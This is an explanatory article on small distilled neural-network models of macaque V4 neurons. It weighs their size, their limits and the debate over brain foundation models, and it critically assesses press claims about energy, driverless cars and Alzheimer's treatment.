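|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | naming objects | 224 | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | naming objects | 64 | 33.2% |
| VGG16 | telling individual pictures apart | 64 | 37.8% |
| AlexNet | telling individual pictures apart | 64 | 41.3% |
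| ResNet-101 | telling individual pictures apart | 64 | 39.9% |

Blurrier images improved the score most in this sequence, which makes sense for an animal with poor eyesight. Changing the training helped more than switching from VGG16 to AlexNet. ResNet-101 is far deeper than either but came within 1.4 percentage points of the best score. Depth is therefore unnecessary for predicting these neurons, but it lowers the score only slightly.

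Nayebi and colleagues contrast the mouse's shallow, low-resolution visual system with the deeper system of primates, so their result can't support the claim that small models suffice for macaque IT. The monkey minimodels are more relevant to primates, but they cover only V1.

### From one neuron to a population

With separate compact models, the total size grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, whereas a shared model needs its early filters only once. For a typical compact model and the preprint's shared V4 model with 50 filters in each early layer, the totals are

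separate models = 12,000 × N

shared model = 30,000 + 884 × N

| Neurons | Separate models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 30,884 |
| 3 | 36,000 | 32,652 |
| 219 | 2,628,000 | 223,596 |

Sharing requires more weights for one or two neurons but fewer for three or more. For 219 neurons, it reduces the number of weights by a factor of almost 12. The reduction cannot exceed a factor of about 14, because each additional neuron still adds 884 weights, compared with 12,000 without sharing.

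With 219 neurons, the individual readouts make up 87% of the shared model. Most of each readout is a 28-by-28 grid that specifies which part of the picture matters to the neuron. Du's readout replaces such a grid with one set of weights for the rows and another for the columns. This would take 28 + 28 + 100 = 156 weights per neuron and cut the shared model's total to about 64,000. However, row and column weights cannot describe a region that runs diagonally across the picture. Cowley's team did not test this version.

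These formulas cannot give the size of a model of all of V4, because the 219 neurons came from small patches of cortex in three monkeys and neurons elsewhere may need other filters. The number of shared weights, 30,000 here, might then have to grow with the population. Du's results suggest that this growth could occur in the second layer, which had to be much wider than the first, where 16 filters sufficed for a whole population. Two-layer networks that the team trained to identify textures also worked well with 16 first-layer filters but needed more than 200 in the second layer for high accuracy.

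Cowley's team varied the number of filters in the shared model's first three layers but not the number of neurons. Repeating the test with 50, 100 and 200 neurons would show whether the number of filters the model needs levels off as neurons are added. Even then, the model would predict only each neuron's average response, not how the responses of many neurons vary together across repeated showings of the same image.

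### What still pictures and a steady gaze leave out

A compact model predicts only an average spike count, so it leaves out the response's time course and variability, both of which may be informative even when the picture doesn't change. Biswas (2026), in *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics*, models the visual system as alternating between working out which features a picture contains and which parts of it belong together. Each estimate revises the other through feedback, so the features' signals keep changing while the picture stays still. The model reproduces known changes in the strength of neurons' responses over time and the decline in their variability while a picture is on the screen.

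A compact model has no feedback, but it may still predict an average spike count that feedback helped to produce. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that V4 works without feedback. To test whether it does, researchers would have to measure how responses develop over time or disrupt the feedback.

The monkeys also had no reason to attend to the pictures, because their only task was to look at a dot. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* describes recordings from two macaques during passive viewing and an object discrimination task. Artificial networks matched IT less well during the task than during passive viewing. Standard benchmarks use passive viewing, so they may overstate how well a model describes vision when an animal is using it for a task.

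In ordinary life, animals also choose where to look. In *Neural computations in the foveal and peripheral visual fields during active search*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that attention at the centre of gaze and attention to the surroundings work together to guide the eyes. Cowley's monkeys had to keep looking at the dot, so the compact models describe peripheral vision with the eyes held still.

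### Modelling video

Running a compact model on every frame of a video and adding up the outputs would not reveal the direction of motion. Suppose a dot moves through positions 1, 2 and 3, and the model's outputs for those positions are a, b and c. The total is a + b + c. If the dot moves the other way, the total is c + b + a, which is the same.

A filter that spans two frames can tell the directions apart. It might add the brightness at one position in the first frame to the brightness one step to the right in the next, then subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. If the dot has a brightness of 1 and moves right by one step, the filter's output is 2 − 1 = 1. If the dot moves left, the sum never exceeds 1, so the output is 0. *STSBench* (2026), a dataset of recordings from motion-sensitive areas of the macaque brain, cites an early model of area MT by Nishimoto and Gallant that used a bank of such space-time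 filters followed by a weighted sum. These filters need more weights than single-frame filters. A first-layer filter in a compact model has 75 weights and would need 375 to span five frames.

According to Pecchia, Cowley's team is extending the models from single images to sequences such as videos, which could help explain how the visual system tracks movement and picks out important details.

Models of how IT responds to moving images will have to explain its late responses as well as its early ones. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 IT sites in two monkeys watching 300-millisecond videos. Networks trained on still images predicted the early responses, at about 90 to 180 milliseconds, fairly well, but did much worse at 480 to 570 milliseconds. Networks trained on video did modestly better in that later period. Cowley's counts end at 150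 milliseconds, so a compact model's score doesn't measure how well it predicts responses that late.

The team then trained decoders to read the direction of an object's motion from either the IT responses or the networks' activity. They tested the decoders on videos in which random pixels moved as the original object had, without its shape or texture. The IT decoders could still read the direction, but those for the video networks performed at chance. The video networks had evidently relied on how an object's appearance changes from frame to frame.

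In August 2026, Kar's *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* compared a broader range of image and video networks with macaque IT and human perception. Most networks trained to recognise the content of videos again did poorly when the appearance changed but the motion stayed the same. Predictive world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop, did much better and matched IT most closely. But no network reproduced the shift in IT from early responses dominated by appearance to later ones that signal motion regardless of appearance.

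Cowley's V4 teacher started from ResNet50, which processes one picture at a time. To repeat the method with video, the team would need a teacher whose features carry information across frames, and Kar's results make predictive world models a promising source of such features. The team would also have to record V4 neurons during many videos, because the comparisons with IT do not show which kinds of motion V4 neurons signal or how small a model of them could be.

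## What a small model explains and what has been claimed for it

Cowley's team made its models small because it wanted to understand V4 neurons as well as predict them. Other groups are building much larger models. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models, large networks that learn from vast amounts of data. The teams expect brain models to keep improving with more data, as language models have. Meta, Stanford University and the brain-implant company Neuralink each released or began building such a model in 2026.

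In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated these models in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. They discussed whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Both questions apply to small models too.

### The case for large models

A large model can cover far more situations than a compact one. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts how the human brain responds to video, sound and language. It learned from over 1,000 hours of functional MRI scans of 720 people, according to *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026). These scans track changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, so each measurement reflects a great many cells. TRIBE v2 can predict responses to new material and in new people several times more accurately than older linear models.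 Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents it as a way to test theories without human subjects.

Adeli (2026) gives an example of such a test in *Noema*. The Noema model also predicts human brain scans. Researchers can alter the activity it predicts for one brain region in response to a picture and calculate how the other regions would respond, which they can rarely do in people. The simulated responses matched the measured correlations between regions more closely than a simpler model's responses did when it was altered in the same way. But correlations are a weak check on a simulated intervention, because two regions that receive signals from a third will rise and fall together even if altering one has no effect on the other. Adeli proposes using Noema to screen hypotheses, and any that pass would still need a real experiment.

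Supporters also have a theoretical reason to expect large models to work. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that patterns spread across many neurons often describe brain function better than specialised neurons do. When monkeys compare two stimuli shown in sequence, for example, every neuron in the prefrontal cortex contributes to both the "what" and "when" signals. Different animals doing the same thing show similar patterns, so a model can learn them from pooled recordings. The patterns may also be useful even if no one understands them, for instance in choosing which neurons to stimulate to move a brain out of a diseased state.

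If the same is true of V4, studying one neuron at a time could miss much of what the area does. However, the essay's examples of shared patterns come mainly from areas involved in decisions and movement. Many V4 neurons have clear preferences, so studying them individually is a reasonable place to start. The essay also describes a foundation model that could use each neuron's relation to the shared patterns to distinguish as many as 11 types of excitatory cell in mice.

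The main obstacle is getting enough data. Another essay in The Transmitter calls for worldwide archives of neural recordings and large computing resources. Stanford plans to collect much of its own data. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people watch and describe natural scenes while scanners record their brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the collection will take five years and that questions remain about whether the model is feasible or would be useful.

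### The case for models that people can read

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that accurate predictions don't guarantee understanding, and that researchers still have to link a model's computations to the mechanisms that produce neural activity. Still, the Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) reports that Pavlick and a colleague expect the training method behind large models to transform the field.

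A further essay in The Transmitter discusses why a model's size matters for understanding. A theory describes many observations briefly enough for a person to simulate it mentally. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, for example, describes a neuron's spike with four variables. An AI system can work with far longer descriptions, so it can make good predictions from a model that no person could follow. Smith made a similar argument to Pecchia, saying that small, interpretable models give researchers an intuition for how the visual system works.

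Even a compact model with about 12,000 parameters is too big to simulate mentally. A person can remember the summary of the dot circuit, with its four curves and two edges, but the preprint doesn't report how well this summary alone predicts anything. The team could find out by removing all the other filters from layer 3 and scoring the remaining network on photographs.

Small models can also become unwieldy in large numbers. *Why neural foundation models work* cites, in discussing foundation models, Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicts. The map is perfectly accurate but useless because of its size. A separate compact model for every neuron in V4 would have the same problem. The shared early filters and the consolidation step are more valuable than any single model because they describe many neurons at once.

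In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) takes a position between the two camps. Toneva argues that researchers can treat AI systems as they treat laboratory animals, altering them and observing the effects, even though engineers did not build these systems to explain the brain. Cowley's team did something similar when it removed filters from the dot detector.

### Small models that start out large

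The two approaches depend on each other more than the debate suggests. Cowley's team needed a large model to find its small ones, since fitting small networks directly to the recordings failed. Bian and colleagues used a V4 model that was built in the same order. Its developers first adapted a general vision network to V4 recordings, then trained a compact network to copy its predictions for a large set of pictures. They also fine-tuned the compact network on the recordings, which Cowley's team did not do. Fine-tuning on real responses can correct mistakes copied from the large model, but with only about 500 pictures per neuron, Cowley's team would have risked overfitting.

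A foundation model could also be the starting point if it predicts single neurons. TRIBE v2 and Noema predict scans, so small copies of them would describe patches of tissue rather than single neurons. A better candidate is the "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained on recordings of mice watching action films. According to Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, it can predict neurons' responses to entirely new visual input.

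A compact model trained on the large model's predictions cannot learn what the large model misses. The typical compact model leaves 45% of a neuron's repeatable variation unpredicted, but the large model already leaves about 40%, so shrinking accounts for only about a ninth of the shortfall. In the preprint, Cowley and colleagues suggest adding more realistic mechanisms to the compact models, such as divisive normalisation, in which the activity of nearby neurons scales down a neuron's response. They say this may lead to even smaller models. It would do little for accuracy if the compact models were still trained on the large model's predictions.

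### Three meanings of "explains"

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. The word can mean a prediction, a mechanism that someone can follow in a model, or one that researchers have found in the brain.

| Meaning | Evidence needed | Evidence from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | accurate responses to new pictures | median score of 0.55 on photographs, but large errors in size for synthesised images |
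| Readable mechanism | steps that a person can follow, and that matter when removed | one dot detector, partly explained |
| Mechanism in tissue | cells and connections that carry out those steps | none yet |

The study's main advance is that its models are easier to interpret. ResNet50 also predicts V4 responses, though less accurately, and it is hard to trace how it predicts a single neuron's response. Tracing this is practical in the compact models, although the preprint does so in detail for only one of the 219.

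The preprint's abstract goes further, saying the results suggest that a V4 neuron's preference is "determined entirely by its consolidation step". The dot detector does not quite fit this claim, because the preprint's main text attributes the detector's preference for several dots largely to the shape of a layer-4 filter, which works on the map that consolidation produces. The *Nature* abstract by Cowley and colleagues no longer says "entirely" and presents the dot mechanism as a source of hypotheses.

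Whether an explanation must include the body depends on the question. An essay in The Transmitter argues that models of the brain should include feedback, biomechanics and modularity. A compact model has no body and no feedback, and the monkeys kept their eyes still. Researchers can still use it to study why a neuron fires at small dots. To learn what that neuron contributes when a monkey searches for food, they would also need to model where the animal looks and what it does next.

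### "Recreated the primate visual system"

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory makes this claim without qualification in the picture caption of its announcement. The study does not support it, because the compact models only predict the responses of single neurons. Cowley and colleagues say in their preprint that they focus on one aspect of vision, the encoding of visual features. They leave attention, adaptation, planning eye movements and perceptual learning to future models, and list all of these as functions of V4.

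In *With help from monkeys, scientists build a leaner AI brain*, Hamilton told NPR listeners that the small model "still does most of what monkey neurons do". This is closer to the evidence, since 0.55 is just over half, but it applies only to average responses to photographs. To recreate primate vision, a model would have to predict the responses of whole populations of neurons across several brain areas and perform visual tasks as well as monkeys do, while making similar mistakes.

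### How brains save energy

NPR's coverage opens by contrasting the human brain, which uses less power than a light bulb, with AI systems that use far more. Hamilton reports Cowley's view that the results suggest how brains "may have found" efficient ways to interpret what they see. This argument is based on the model's small number of parameters, as the preprint's methods describe no measurement of energy use in either a brain or a computer.

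That number is a poor guide to energy use, because a network applies the same weights at every position in a picture. Each weight in a compact model's first layer is used in 112 × 112 = 12,544 multiplications per picture. The table gives approximate totals calculated from the layer sizes in the preprint, assuming that the compact model's five layers output 50, 50, 8, 8 and 6 maps. The shared model is the small V4 network with 50 filters in each early layer.

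| Multiplications per picture, in millions | One neuron | 219 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, without its ResNet50 layers | 4,500 | 4,700 |
| Separate compact models | 60 | 13,200 |
| Shared model | 77 | 94 |

For one neuron, the compact model needs about 75 times fewer multiplications than the large model's own layers, a much smaller reduction than the 5,000-fold cut in parameters. For all 219 neurons, separate compact models need almost three times as many multiplications as those layers, because each model repeats the early filtering. Even with the whole of ResNet50 included, at roughly 4 billion multiplications, the large model would need fewer than the separate compact models. The shared model needs far fewer than either, so it is better evidence that V4 responses can be computed with little arithmetic, though multiplication counts don't measure energy use.

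A brain cannot reuse weights in this way, and it uses energy whenever its cells signal. To show that consolidation is efficient, researchers would have to compare a consolidated circuit with another that produces the same responses, estimate the spikes and synapses each needs, and check those estimates against energy use in real tissue.

### Smaller AI and self-driving cars

In NPR's written report, Cowley also reasons that if brains do more than AI systems with less complex models, those systems could probably be smaller and simpler. Self-driving cars, for instance, might run on less powerful computers and still tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. Pecchia is more cautious, writing that insights from the models "could help" make computer vision more robust.

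The study does not test this idea. A compact model has to reproduce one number for each picture, a much narrower task than finding every pedestrian in a street. Shrinking networks is also not a new idea in AI. Cowley's team took distillation and pruning from machine learning, and the object-recognition networks in its comparison included MobileNet, which engineers designed to be small enough for phones.

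Driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities, so the open question is whether ideas from V4 would reduce the computing power these cars need. An engineer could test this by building shared early filters and a consolidation step into a network that detects pedestrians, then comparing it with a conventionally compressed network on the same footage. The comparison would have to measure missed pedestrians and false alarms as well as electricity use. It should also include unusual scenes, because the compact models badly overestimated responses to synthesised images.

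The only outside scientist quoted in NPR's coverage is Mitya Chklovskii, a group leader at the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. He took no part in the study, but he has an indirect connection to it because the Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain provided some of its funding. Chklovskii says compact models inspired by biology could lead to more powerful and humanlike AI. They could also help scientists understand human brains, if they replicate strategies found in nature.

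But Chklovskii thinks that making AI models smaller won't be enough for them to match the brain. His example is that people recognise a friend's face from many angles, even with a suntan or a new haircut. The NPR report adds that AI systems struggle with such tasks even on supercomputers. That is no longer true in general, since phones routinely recognise their owners despite changes in hairstyle, angle and lighting.

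Chklovskii's wider argument, which does not depend on that example, suggests that today's AI rests on a twentieth-century understanding of the brain. He told Hamilton that biological neurons take in something like video, while AI works from snapshots. Many AI systems now learn from video, so the contrast is less sharp than it was. His criticism does apply to the compact models, which process only still pictures and use a design that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. Making these models even smaller would not address it. Kar's finding that predictive video models matched IT best gives some support to Chklovskii's emphasis on moving images.

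### Pictures as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease

The boldest claim is about medicine. Cowley told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that people with Alzheimer's lose synapses, the connections between neurons. If researchers knew which images drive neurons to communicate, he said, "we can potentially rebuild synapses once thought lost to disease". Samuel Diamond, who wrote the announcement, asks "Who knows?" and imagines people one day treating neurodegenerative disease by looking at special pictures. Cowley was more modest when he spoke to NPR, suggesting that the model could help scientists study what goes wrong in such diseases.

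The idea became more specific when the website Neuroscience News adapted the announcement as Diamond's *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, with extra context from its own staff. The article answers the question of whether pictures can really treat Alzheimer's with "That's the dream!" and suggests that specialised images might keep synapses "from withering away".

Cowley's experiments provide only the first step of this argument, showing that a model can choose pictures that make a V4 neuron fire more strongly for a fraction of a second. The team did not study animals with Alzheimer's, measure synapses or test whether the pictures had any lasting effect. A neuron's firing does not show whether its connections to other neurons have become stronger. The memory loss typical of early Alzheimer's is associated mainly with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, not V4.

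Researchers would first have to show that repeatedly viewing chosen pictures preserves or restores synapses in animals with a similar disease, and that ordinary pictures do not work as well. They would then need a way to choose pictures for patients without implanting electrodes, followed by a controlled trial that measured memory and daily functioning. Most treatments that look promising in the laboratory fail at some stage of this process. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026), a review of the past decade of brain research, includes among its themes that "translational neuroscience continues to be hard".
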